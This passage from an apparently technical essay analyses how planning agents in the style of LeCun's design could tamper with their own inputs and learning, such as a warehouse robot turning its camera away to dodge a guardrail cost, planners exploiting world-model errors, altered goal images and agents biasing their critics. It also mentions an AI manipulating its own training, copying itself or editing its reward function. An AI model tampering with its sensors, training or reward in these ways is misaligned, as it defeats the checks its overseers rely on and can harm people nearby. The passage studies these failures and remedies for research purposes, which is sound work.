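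Cohen also argues that small acts of tampering would not serve as a warning. A far-sighted agent would foresee that people will shut it down if it does anything that looks bad, so it would not tamper noticeably until it could prevent that. The warehouse robot would not wait, because its planning period ends before anyone could react and it therefore does not take shutdown into account. It would still have a reason to turn a camera, even though its short planning period removes the reason to take over the world.

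### When the cost function is built in

LeCun's agent does not have to infer its goal, because its cost functions are part of its design. This might seem to make it immune to Cohen's argument, since it has no ambiguous reward to interpret.

The ambiguity was the only thing that could have helped, because Cohen's agent begins with two models, one of which would lead it to improve the world, and it gives up that model only after an experiment. The designers of LeCun's agent have already settled the matter in favor of the signal by defining the guardrail cost on the encoded state. In the interview, Cohen considers a similar agent, one already convinced that it should maximize the score it observes, and says that it too would try to intervene in its observation of the score.

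The argument therefore does not need to assume that the agent forms and tests hypotheses about the source of reward, and three narrower conditions replace that assumption. The world model has to predict how a tampering action would change the encoded state, the planner has to find a plan that includes the action, and that plan has to have a lower cost than the alternatives. An agent could meet all three conditions without any concept of reward, or of itself as something with a goal. It would only need to predict that turning the camera left removes the person from the encoded state.

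Building in the cost could in principle help if the designers could build in the distal version, which depends on the aisle itself. But a function inside a computer has to rely on information about the aisle, so the closest they can come is a cost based on the agent's best estimate of what is there.

### Whether trained agents aim at reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner rejects a premise that both arguments seem to share. He argues that training an agent with reward does not generally produce an agent that tries to get reward. The essay is mainly about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Reward changes the network in these methods, but the network need not represent or pursue reward.

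Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which were mostly about trash. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does and considers pressing it. Turner sees no reason why it would, because nothing has strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. A robot that wants the trash put away can also foresee that if it trained itself to press buttons, it would stop putting trash away. He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

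He also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that aim at reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their goal. And if the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, training selects for reaching the object just as strongly as it selects for reward.

Cohen gives two replies. First, he imagines an agent that has to play a long series of unfamiliar video games. It can do well only if it treats some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it could tamper with that observation. Second, he finds it implausible that an agent could get far more reward than any human without trying to. As for evolution, he thinks it is slow and can learn only from actual lives. A learning algorithm with a world model can also train on imagined situations. Evolution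 has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but an algorithm could simulate a world with them and adjust the policy in advance.

The video-game reply does not establish as much as Cohen needs. A player can use the score to learn what counts as playing well and still not care about a score it faked. Cohen would say that such a player is convinced of a distal model, in which reward comes from playing well, and that this requires a strong built-in bias. So the two sides disagree mostly about how common that bias will be in trained agents, which is an empirical question.

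Turner has since moved somewhat closer to Cohen's view. In a follow-up, he withdraws the argument that an agent cannot learn to seek reward early in training because it does not yet know what reward is. Language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. Partly for this reason, he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

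### An agent that searches for low cost

Turner's objection applies much less to LeCun's planner. It concerns what a network comes to optimize as a result of training, whereas the planner is explicitly programmed to minimize cost.

Turner accepts something close to this. He says in the 2022 essay that AIXI would optimize reward, although he thinks AIXI has little relevance to real systems. In a footnote on model-based methods, he says he would not expect a tree search to optimize reward if it uses a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. He suggests that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation comes from search when it acts. By that standard, LeCun's planner is much closer to AIXI than the trash robot is.

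The trash robot leaves the button alone because it judges a future by whether the trash gets put away, and pressing the button doesn't put it away. This doesn't protect the planner either, because the planner judges a future in which the camera faces the wall by the encoded state it predicts, which has no person in it.

Two parts of LeCun's design are closer to the systems Turner has in mind. The fast policy learns to imitate the planner and does not minimize a cost when it acts, so it would turn the camera only in situations like those where the planner had done so. The critic resembles the network in Turner's tree search, because training determines which states it scores as promising. If most of a plan's predicted cost came from the critic, and the critic had learned only from honest behavior, the planner might not predict a lower cost from turning the camera. The guardrail cost does not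 depend on the agent's experience in this way.

A planner may also fail to tamper because its search is too weak. Suppose it improves its plans by making small changes to each action and keeping those that lower the total. Starting from the plan of driving past in full view, it considers turning the camera by one degree. The person is still in the picture, so the guardrail cost stays at 10 while the effort goes up slightly. The planner discards the change and never finds the ninety-degree turn that would reduce the total to 1. A planner that also tries large changes, or samples many action sequences, would find it. Designers who improved the search for ordinary reasons, such as finding shorter routes, would therefore lose this accidental protection.

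## Plans that look cheap only to the agent's own model

The camera plan works because the world model correctly predicts that turning the camera will remove the person from the encoded state. A strong search can also find plans that have a low predicted cost only because the model is wrong. These adversarial plans have a high true cost and don't require interfering with any sensor.

Suppose the warehouse robot is two meters from the person, and its guardrail allows it to come no closer than one meter. Its world model predicts only half the distance that the wheels actually carry it. The planner picks a plan that the model predicts will move the robot forward one meter. All the predicted states are safe, the guardrail is intact, and the camera points down the aisle the whole time. But the robot rolls two meters and hits the person.

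The error can also come from the encoder. If it gives a crouching person nearly the same numbers as empty floor, driving ahead has a low predicted cost even if the world model is perfect.

### How the cross-entropy method searches

Planners of this kind often use the cross-entropy method, which improves a plan by repeated sampling. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a typical version. LeWorldModel is a small world model that learns from pixels, and LeCun is one of its authors. One of its test tasks is Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The search goes as follows:

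1. Start with a bell-shaped probability distribution over action sequences, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 300 action sequences from it.
3. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its cost, which is the squared distance between the final predicted state and the encoding of a picture of the goal.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest costs.
5. Set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the 30 survivors.
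6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 30 rounds, then return the mean as the plan.

One would expect more rounds to give a better plan, or at least not a worse one. To see why they can make it worse, let c be a plan's true cost and e the amount by which the model underestimates it. The planner ranks plans by their predicted cost,

ĉ = c − e,

so it favors plans with a low c and also plans with a high e. In the first rounds, the candidates end up in very different places, and the differences in c dominate. Later, most candidates have a low predicted cost, there is little left to gain by reducing c, and the ranking depends more on e. The survivors are then increasingly the plans that the model misjudges, and the next round draws its samples from around them.

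A larger search is also more likely to come across a rare error. If one candidate in a thousand has a near-zero predicted cost by mistake, a sample of 300 has about a one-in-four chance of containing such a candidate. A sample of 9,000, which is 30 rounds of 300, is almost certain to contain one. (The later rounds are not independent samples, but once a few mistakes survive, concentrating the search around them makes further ones more likely.)

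### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. They used the developers' released versions of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, with 30 rounds of 300 candidates each. In two tasks, Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to go through a door into another room. In the third, Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube to a target. After every round, they executed the current plan in the simulator, always from the same starting point, and computed its true cost by encoding the resulting image.

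On all three tasks, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 during the search, while the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose. On Wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and had fallen to 39% after 30. When the search ran for 60 rounds, the success rate fell to 28%.

They define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems that at least one round solved but the final plan failed. The rate was 52% on Wall, 16% on Cube and 7% on TwoRoom. They then extended the test to thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, including a third world model, JEPA-WM, and a second sampling method, MPPI. Seven combinations had rates between 14% and 68%. The other six had rates of at most 8%, including two with a rate of zero.

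The measurements fit the explanation in terms of c and e. With DINO-WM on Wall, on average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20.

Tian and colleagues also traced the Wall failures to a flaw in the training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored position labels. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the true change in position, as in the warehouse robot example. Its error on held-out data looked normal because those data contained the same mistake. When they fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and success rose from 39% to 82%.

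*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) had earlier suggested that the cross-entropy method was fairly safe. It compared the method with a planner that follows gradients through the world model. On a maze task, the gradient planner steadily reduced the predicted cost without getting closer to the goal, while the cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between predicted and true costs. Tian and colleagues likewise found an adversarial rate of 0% with the same world model on the same maze, but they also tested tasks where the method does badly.

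Agrawal and colleagues tried two remedies for the gradient planner. The first was to retrain the model on the planner's own trajectories, with the simulator supplying the real outcomes. This helped in the maze but made no difference on Push-T or Wall. The second was to train the model on examples perturbed to increase its error. This worked better, raising success in the maze from 68% to 98%. They think it worked better because it makes the predicted cost change more smoothly with the actions, which leaves fewer false minima for the planner to settle in.

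### Trying to catch adversarial plans

An agent that could recognize its adversarial plans could reject them. Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could tell failing plans from successful ones, on problems that the search had solved at some point. On a scale where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect separation, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing on both. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.63.

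Novelty scores fail here because the predicted future of an adversarial plan looks ordinary. The search selects plans whose predicted future ends near the goal, and the goal is a familiar kind of scene. The planned actions are only sometimes more revealing. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the range of the training data, and forcing all of them into that range left the adversarial rate at 16%.

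Tian and colleagues propose checking a plan against the states the world model predicts for it. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states, which are five actions apart in these models, and estimates the total action that would take the agent from one to the other. The check penalizes the plan if it calls for a much larger movement than the predicted states show. They call this the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back. It doesn't require retraining the world model, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time in their main tests.

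| Task and model | Adversarial rate | Success, single plan | Single plan with check | Success, replanning | Replanning with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 52% | 39% | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| Cube, LeWorldModel | 16% | 64% | 79% | 70% | 81% |
| TwoRoom, LeWorldModel | 7% | 77% | 81% | 85% | 87% |

Stopping the search early is simpler than the check but works less well. Even when stopped at its best round, the unmodified planner solved only 56% of the Wall problems and 68% of the Cube problems. The check raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them significantly. It did not significantly help the others and may hurt them. With JEPA-WM on Push-T, success fell from 67% to 52%.

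The check is a good fix for a planner that exploits its model's mistakes, but the camera plan would pass it. That plan's predicted states show the view swinging from the aisle to the wall, and the small network would correctly infer from them that the camera turned.

### When the distance itself is wrong

Perfect predictions would not be enough if the cost function misjudged them. In these planners the cost is a distance between encodings, and Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, point out that an encoding can contain the relevant facts without giving them much influence on that distance. (JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture, is LeCun's name for models that predict encodings rather than pixels.)

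In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) isolated this problem by leaving out the world model. In their main task, a ball must travel from one room to another through a doorway. They rendered a true image of the ball at every allowed position, encoded each image, and measured its distance from the encoded goal image. When the ball is just across the wall from the goal, this distance is small, although the ball still has a long way to travel.

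They then measured how often, in a pair of positions, the one with the shorter route to the goal also had the lower cost. On layouts with the wall and doorway in new places, this was true for 71.9% of pairs, but for positions in the opposite room it was true for only 48.5%, which is about chance. A small network trained on the order of images along successful routes raised these figures to 85.8% and 77.1%. On the original layout, it raised planning success from 54% to 98% with the same encoder, world model and search settings. This is consistent with the earlier result that a better objective could restore successful planning toward distant goals.

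A guardrail could have the same weakness if designers computed it as the distance from an example of a dangerous scene. A person at the far end of an aisle takes up few pixels, so their presence might barely change the encoding.

### Images that an outsider has altered

Someone other than the agent can also exploit an encoder. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) changed LeWorldModel's goal image in ways a person would not notice, and success on Push-T fell from 87% to 32% across 300 episodes. Random changes of up to twice the size had no effect, so the encoder is sensitive to particular changes rather than to changes in general. An attacker who knows the encoder's weights can find those changes.

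The altered image made the encoder represent the block in a different position, so the planner worked toward a false goal. An unaltered picture of that false goal would have reduced success to 18%, so the attack achieved most of the possible reduction. Altering the live camera images instead of the goal image did about as much damage.

LeWorldModel has a built-in warning signal called surprise, which measures the difference between the predicted encoded state and the actual one. The signal flagged every case in which a single camera image was altered, but only about half of those in which all the images were altered consistently. It cannot detect a false goal image, because the world model never predicts the goal image.

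### Byrnes's two generalization problems

Byrnes anticipated failures like these in a 2023 post on LeCun's paper. He identifies two parts of the agent that have to score situations unlike the ones they learned from. The frozen network in the intrinsic cost learned from labeled video frames but has to score whatever the agent perceives later, and the critic learned from past intrinsic costs but has to score plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Byrnes adds that the agent makes both problems adversarial because it searches for whatever scores best, including the scoring function's worst mistakes.

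Byrnes's example for the frozen network is an AI that plays odd textures to itself on a loop. It starts by watching films of happy people, which trigger the network meant to detect joy in people nearby, and then edits films of its own to raise the network's score further. Byrnes does not find this very scary until the AI notices that people might want to turn the film off.

His example for the critic is an AI that can invent new technology and so has plans available that would change the world more than anything in history. If the critic mistakenly gives one of these plans a very low cost, the search will tend to find it. The agent would score the plan as a brilliant solution, even though people watching would see that it exploits an error.

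Some evidence suggests that critics make large errors of this kind. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a planner whose critic predicts future reward. The critic overestimated this reward by 15% on a standing task for a simple one-legged robot and by 2,159% on a running task for a simulated humanoid with 61 controls. They argue that the errors last because the planner, which collects the training data, avoids many of the situations that the critic overrates, so the critic never learns what happens there. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) also notes that planners of this type can exploit an inaccurate critic to find action sequences that look better than they are.

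A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that LeCun's cost module takes encoded states as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might lessen the problem with the frozen network but would not remove it, and the experiments on latent world models suggest he was right. He also noted that if the encoder keeps learning, the numbers that represent a person today may represent something else next month, and a fixed cost function would then score them wrongly. LeCun's paper does not resolve this difficulty. Designers could freeze the encoder too, as in DINO-WM, but then it could not learn to recognize anything new.

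One could also penalize the agent for entering unfamiliar situations. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) he predicts that people would eventually weaken the penalty, because it would rule out the novel plans they build such agents to find. A more immediate problem is that a penalty on unfamiliar predicted states would have missed most of the adversarial plans in Tian and colleagues' experiments, because the predicted endings of those plans looked like ordinary training images.

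### Imagined errors, attacks and deliberate tampering

Unlike an adversarial plan, the film does raise the joy score when the AI plays it. The AI gets the score it predicted, although nobody nearby is happy.

| | What is wrong | Cost computed once the plan has run |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial plan that exploits the world model | The agent's prediction | High, because the new observation shows the real outcome |
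| Outsider's attack | An image that someone else altered | Whatever the altered image produces |
| Agent's own misleading input | The data that the agent causes its sensors to deliver | Low, as predicted |

The agents in these experiments had no action that changed the relation between the scene and their cameras, so the results on adversarial plans and outside attacks are only indirect evidence about tampering.

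The experiments show that ordinary search will exploit a flaw the designers have not noticed. The Wall planner had no concept of deception and no representation of its own errors, yet it gave up working plans to exploit a labeling mistake that the developers' tests had missed. Designers should therefore not count on a planner to overlook a useful trick just because it is strange. Turning a camera is much simpler than most of the plans in these experiments.

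The results on altered images show that very effective misleading inputs exist, but a robot would have trouble producing them. The attackers used the encoder's weights and adjusted individual pixels, and a robot arm cannot easily do either. Random changes had no effect, so the robot is unlikely to find such an image by accident, and a world model trained on ordinary scenes would have little basis for predicting the image's effect. Crude tampering, such as turning or covering a camera, therefore seems more likely to come first. Subtle tampering is much easier for an agent that controls a screen and can watch its score while it adjusts the picture, like the one in Byrnes's example.

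Making the world model more accurate reduces one problem and worsens the other. Correcting the labels on Wall removed most of the adversarial plans, because their low costs existed only in the model's predictions. The camera plan's cost is actually low, so a more accurate model makes the planner more likely to find it.

### What replanning corrects

Maes and colleagues have their agent replan from new observations partly because prediction errors build up over a long plan. Replanning can compensate very well for a wrong world model. If the warehouse robot that moves twice as far as predicted executes only the first fifth of its one-meter plan, it moves 40 centimeters instead of 20. The next observation shows that it is 1.6 meters from the person, so its new plan is shorter. If the robot continues like this, it approaches the one-meter limit without crossing it.

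The robot that carries out its whole plan before looking again hits the person. LeWorldModel's planner also carries out its whole plan, 25 time steps long, before it replans. That may be fine for pushing a block around a screen, where a failed attempt only wastes time, but a guardrail has to prevent harm on the first attempt.

In the tests by Tian and colleagues, replanning helped on all three tasks, but by very different amounts. On Wall, the second plan raised the success rate to 88%, although the standard procedure for that task also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. On Cube, replanning raised the success rate only to 70%, and adding the round-trip check raised it to 81%.

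Replanning helps much less when the cost function or its input is wrong, because every new plan repeats the mistake. The planner that Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested replanned throughout, but with the original cost it succeeded only 54% of the time. When the ball started in the opposite room from the goal, it succeeded in 6 of 25 cases. LeWorldModel also replanned during the attacks by Bhosikar and colleagues, but each new plan aimed at the same false goal.

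Replanning after the camera plan can make things worse. The robot turns its camera to the wall, takes a new observation, and finds no person in it, as predicted. Unless its encoded state tracks people who are out of view, the next search starts from an apparently empty aisle. Driving ahead then has a guardrail cost of 0, without the added cost of turning the camera.

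## Whether an agent can bias the critic it learns from

When the warehouse robot turns its camera to the wall and drives past a person, it also stores a record of the drive. Its critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost, later learns from that record. One misleading record could therefore change how the robot scores its plans long after it points the camera back at the aisle.

### How the critic learns from memory

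In LeCun's 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost module writes three things to memory during planning: the time τ, the encoded state s(τ), and the intrinsic cost I(s(τ)). To train the critic V, the agent retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost from δ steps later. It then adjusts V to reduce the loss

L = ‖I(s(τ+δ)) − V(s(τ))‖²,

which is the squared difference between the cost that followed and the cost that the critic predicted. LeCun presents this as the simplest case. The critic could also learn to predict a discounted sum of later costs, or a probability distribution over them.

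With a squared loss, the best prediction for a state is the average of the costs that followed it in memory, so the critic's accuracy depends on how representative the memory is. LeCun notes that the diversity of the world model's training data depends on the agent's actions. The same is true of the critic's data, because the agent has no record of what would have happened on a route it didn't take.

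In LeCun's design, the memory can also hold states that the world model imagined during planning, along with their intrinsic costs. These imagined states can fill some of these gaps if the world model is accurate. If it isn't, the memory could record an adversarial plan's imagined low cost, and the critic would learn the world model's mistake.

An agent can bias its critic unintentionally, when the experiences it chooses for ordinary reasons turn out to be unrepresentative. It can also falsify the records by tampering with its inputs, or deliberately steer the critic by choosing experiences for what the critic will learn from them.

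### One bad pass

Suppose the robot can reach the loading dock through the aisle or by a longer route. A pass through the aisle costs 0 when it is empty, which is 90% of the time, and 10 when someone is standing there, so its true average cost is 1.0. The longer route always costs 0.8. The robot tries the aisle twice, and from then on takes whichever route has the lower predicted cost.

| Bad passes in the first two | Probability | Critic's estimate for the aisle | Next trip |
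|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0 | Aisle |
| One | 18% | 5.0 | Longer route |
| Two | 1% | 10 | Longer route |

A robot with an estimate of 5.0 stays out of the aisle, so it gathers no more data there and its estimate remains five times too high.

An estimate of 0 is also wrong, but it makes the robot return to the aisle, where it will eventually meet someone. If that happens by the twelfth pass, the estimate jumps to at least 10/12, or 0.83, and the robot switches to the longer route. If it happens later, the robot may have to meet someone more than once before it switches, but it will eventually do so because the true average is above 0.8.

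This asymmetry biases the critic even though every record is accurate. After two passes, the average estimate across many such robots is exactly 1.0. If the robots with an estimate of 0 then make two more passes and the others make none, the average rises to 1.4, because the low estimates move toward the truth while the high ones stay the same.

The exaggerated estimate does no harm at first, since the longer route does have a lower cost. But if construction work raises the cost of the longer route to 3 per trip, the robot will keep taking it to avoid an aisle with a cost of 1.

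Economists and psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, offered it as an alternative to the view that people and organizations avoid risk and change because of their character or culture. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to learners that keep sampling an option but do so less often when they believe it is worse.

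Exploration helps because a robot that occasionally returns to the aisle will slowly correct its estimate. LeCun suggests including curiosity in the intrinsic cost, which could have this effect.

A guardrail should err toward too much caution rather than too little. But overly optimistic estimates are corrected only if the agent goes where its critic predicts low costs. Agents don't always do this, which is how Lin and colleagues explain the lasting overestimates in their simulated robots.

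### When bad passes leave no trace

Suppose something mutes the robot's person sensor in the aisle, so that the robot records its bad passes as 0. The critic's estimate is then 0, and the robot takes the aisle on every trip, even though it drives past a person on one trip in ten. Further passes will not correct the estimate. The training loss is also 0, so the critic is perfect by the measure that the designers use to train it.

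Muting only some of the bad passes can make the worse route look better in the long run. If the sensor misses a share m of them, the recorded average for the aisle is 1 − m, which is below 0.8 whenever m is greater than 0.2. Missing a quarter of the bad passes is therefore enough. Exploration doesn't help, because each extra pass through the aisle adds to the same misleading average.

In his April 2026 lecture, LeCun recommends using reinforcement learning only when planning fails to produce the predicted outcome, to adjust the world model or the critic. This would save a lot of trial and error. But neither of the lasting errors in this example would trigger an adjustment. The robot that avoids the aisle never tests its prediction about the aisle, and the robot with the muted sensor records the cost of 0 that it predicted.

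The camera plan falsifies records in the same way. Before the robot turns its camera, its encoded state contains a person ahead. A few steps later, with the camera pointed at the wall, the guardrail cost is 0. The critic trains on this pair and learns not to predict high costs when a person is ahead. The planner relies on the critic to estimate costs beyond its planning period, so it now has less reason to choose routes that avoid people. The robot may then reach a person when its camera mount is jammed and it can't turn the camera away.

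This input tampering turns into feedback tampering because the false input also becomes training data. The robot did not have to aim at the feedback tampering, or even represent it.

### When an agent would want a biased critic

The planner described so far has no reason to steer its critic. It minimizes the predicted cost of the states within its planning period, and those states don't include the critic's parameters. Two plans that differ only in how they will affect the critic's training therefore get the same score. To steer the critic deliberately, the agent needs an objective that takes into account how the later critic will affect its actions, and a world model that can predict how training will change the critic.

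Even then, the agent might choose not to bias its critic. Suppose a far-sighted robot has accurate estimates for both routes, 1.0 for the aisle and 0.8 for the longer route. It predicts that permanently muting its sensor would eventually send it through the aisle on every trip. Whether it mutes the sensor depends on how it scores those later trips.

| How the robot scores later trips | Cost per trip if it mutes the sensor | Cost per trip if it doesn't | Result |
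|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores them | – | – | Indifferent |
| By its present critic | 1.0 | 0.8 | Leaves the sensor alone |
| By the intrinsic costs it will record | 0 | 0.8 | Mutes the sensor |
| By the later critic's own predictions | 0 | 0.8 | Mutes the sensor |

A robot that scores later trips by the costs it will record is doing ordinary input tampering over a longer period. The biased critic helps it reach low recorded costs by sending it to the place where the sensor is muted. Biasing the critic is an end in itself only for a robot that scores the future by the later critic's own predictions. Any experience that made the critic predict low costs everywhere would satisfy that robot's objective.

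The robot that uses its present critic predicts that muting the sensor would make it choose the worse route, so it has a reason to keep the sensor working. Some designs apply this idea by making the agent ignore future changes to its cost function.

### Why people avoid heroin

People often behave like the robot that uses its present critic. In his post on LeCun's paper, Byrnes says that an AI that could win praise by drugging people would not necessarily want to, for a reason similar to why he isn't trying to get heroin.

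Byrnes explains why in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. He thinks the human brain has a built-in reward function and a learned value function, which acts as the critic. The reward function would score taking an addictive drug as good. But a person who has never taken the drug evaluates the plan with their value function, which scores it as bad, so they avoid it. Some people even change their reward function to match their value function, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram to make drinking unpleasant.

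The person in this example refuses the drug because they foresee that it would change what they want. So the foresight an agent needs to bias its critic can also prevent tampering.

This protection may end after the first dose, because the value function then learns from the reward that followed and assigns a higher value to the next dose. An agent's first exposure can also be accidental. If the robot bumps its camera mount and the guardrail cost drops to 0, the critic will train on that record even if the robot would not have chosen to bump the mount.

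Hibbard makes a similar argument about methamphetamine, but says he does not become an addict because his motives are defined in terms of his model of the world. If he is right, his protection comes from what his motives refer to, which makes it more secure than the protection in Byrnes's account, which depends on what the value function happens to have learned so far.

The argument also applies less well to LeCun's planner than to people. In Byrnes's account, people evaluate far-sighted plans mainly with the learned function. LeCun's planner adds the intrinsic cost of every predicted state to the critic's prediction, so it already counts the pleasure of the dose when it compares plans. Suppose a dose would lower the intrinsic cost by 5 within the planning period. The planner will reject it only if the critic predicts more than 5 in extra costs afterward.

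The critic could learn to predict high costs from a drug that damages the body, because the damage would show up later as intrinsic cost. It is much less likely to learn to predict them from a muted sensor, because muting removes the costs the critic would have learned from.

An agent that protects its critic can also be bad for its designers. A robot that wrongly estimates the aisle at 5.0, and scores its future by that estimate, has a reason to avoid training runs that would send it back there. Byrnes notes that experience normally corrects the value function after the agent has carried out a plan. That correction comes too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself elsewhere or edit its reward function. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2026) lists an AI manipulating its own training as one obstacle to making the learned value function agree with the reward function.

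### Learning processes an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes a closely related problem, in which an agent learns its reward function while already trying to maximize it. The paper represents the learning process by P(R | h), the probability that the process gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations.

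The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. If μ stands for a possible environment, this means

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all environments. The agent's actions affect how much it learns about μ, but not which reward function goes with μ.

Being unriggable is a weaker property. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. A process is unriggable if, from any point on, the expected value of e(h) does not depend on the agent's policy. The agent may still be able to influence what it learns in a particular case, but it can't shift the expected result toward a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

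The running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever the parent says. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the expected result is the same whichever parent the child asks, but the actual answer may differ, so the process is unriggable but influenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

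Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld where each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. Money lies just north of the agent and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each reward function half weight. The benchmark agent's correct career is whatever the mother would say if asked, which makes its learning process uninfluenceable.

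| What the agent expects the parents to say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Score by its own reward function | Score by the mother's answer | Benchmark agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother: banker; father: doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both: doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

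When the parents disagree, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but it visits her anyway because only the visit changes its reward function. Going straight to the money would have earned it 0.4 more reward than making the detour first, under either reward function. When both parents would say doctor, the agent does better by its own measure if it never learns this.

Refusing to ask resembles staying out of the aisle, except that the agent refuses because of what it would learn by asking. The comparison with LeCun's critic is inexact because the critic predicts a true average cost and can be wrong about it, whereas the child's reward function is whatever the parent says. But the planner minimizes the critic's output along with its other costs, so an agent that gives weight to its later critic's output could benefit from similar tricks.

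By analogy with their test, the critic in the route example is riggable, because the average estimate was 1.0 or 1.4 depending on which robots went back. A learner that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule would avoid this problem. It would combine two passes with its prior beliefs about aisles instead of jumping to 5.0, and it could not expect to shift its estimate in a chosen direction by choosing where to look. But it would have to know when its sensor was muted, or it would treat false records as evidence.

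Armstrong and colleagues think that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback because designers want to be able to correct an agent's goals, and to make the process unriggable they have to decide a great deal in advance.

### Incentives that training can reveal

The procedure that trains agents may give weight to an agent's later self even if no agent's objective does. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can raise their scores by changing the data they will receive. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the learner doesn't act on it. Changes to the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the scoring stays the same.

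One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the experimenters set the agent to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect.

The agents did defect under an ordinary learning method. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. Each agent still counted only its immediate reward, but agents that had cooperated earlier were collecting the benefits, so the procedure tended to copy them.

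A second test involved no rewards. The learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best guess was 0 for each. But guessing more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict next time. Population-based training often led learners to make this bad guess to get easier data later.

The same could happen in a warehouse. If a company trains twenty robots and keeps copying those with the lowest recorded costs, a robot whose person sensor came loose in the aisle will record 0 per trip, while robots with working sensors record 0.8. The company will copy the robot with the loose sensor, even though no robot planned this.

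The failure in the prisoner's dilemma also occurred without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, again counting only immediate reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the agent's tendency to repeat its actions, which distorts the data it learns from.

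A short calculation shows how. Let p be the share of an action's records in which the agent had made the same choice in the previous round. The average recorded rewards are then

defect: −0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − p,

cooperate: 0p − 1(1 − p) = p − 1.

If the previous choice is equally likely to be either, p is 0.5 and defecting correctly looks better, with an estimated value of 0 against −0.5 for cooperating. Once p is above 0.75, cooperating looks better, because the estimates attribute the effects of the last round's choice to this round's. In practice p changes as the agent switches between actions, which may be why only some runs failed. Even so, the agent's own behavior clearly biases its value estimates, without any intent or false records.

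As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents through copies of the environment, so that when one agent cooperated, a different agent benefited. This reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most settings, though it still reached 20% in some small populations.

The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where showing an article raises a user's interest in similar articles, and users who dislike what they see become less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained normally. The simulated users were susceptible by design, so the result doesn't measure how easily real readers change, but it does show that a routine change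 in training can increase an effect that nobody rewarded directly.

### Language models that resist their training

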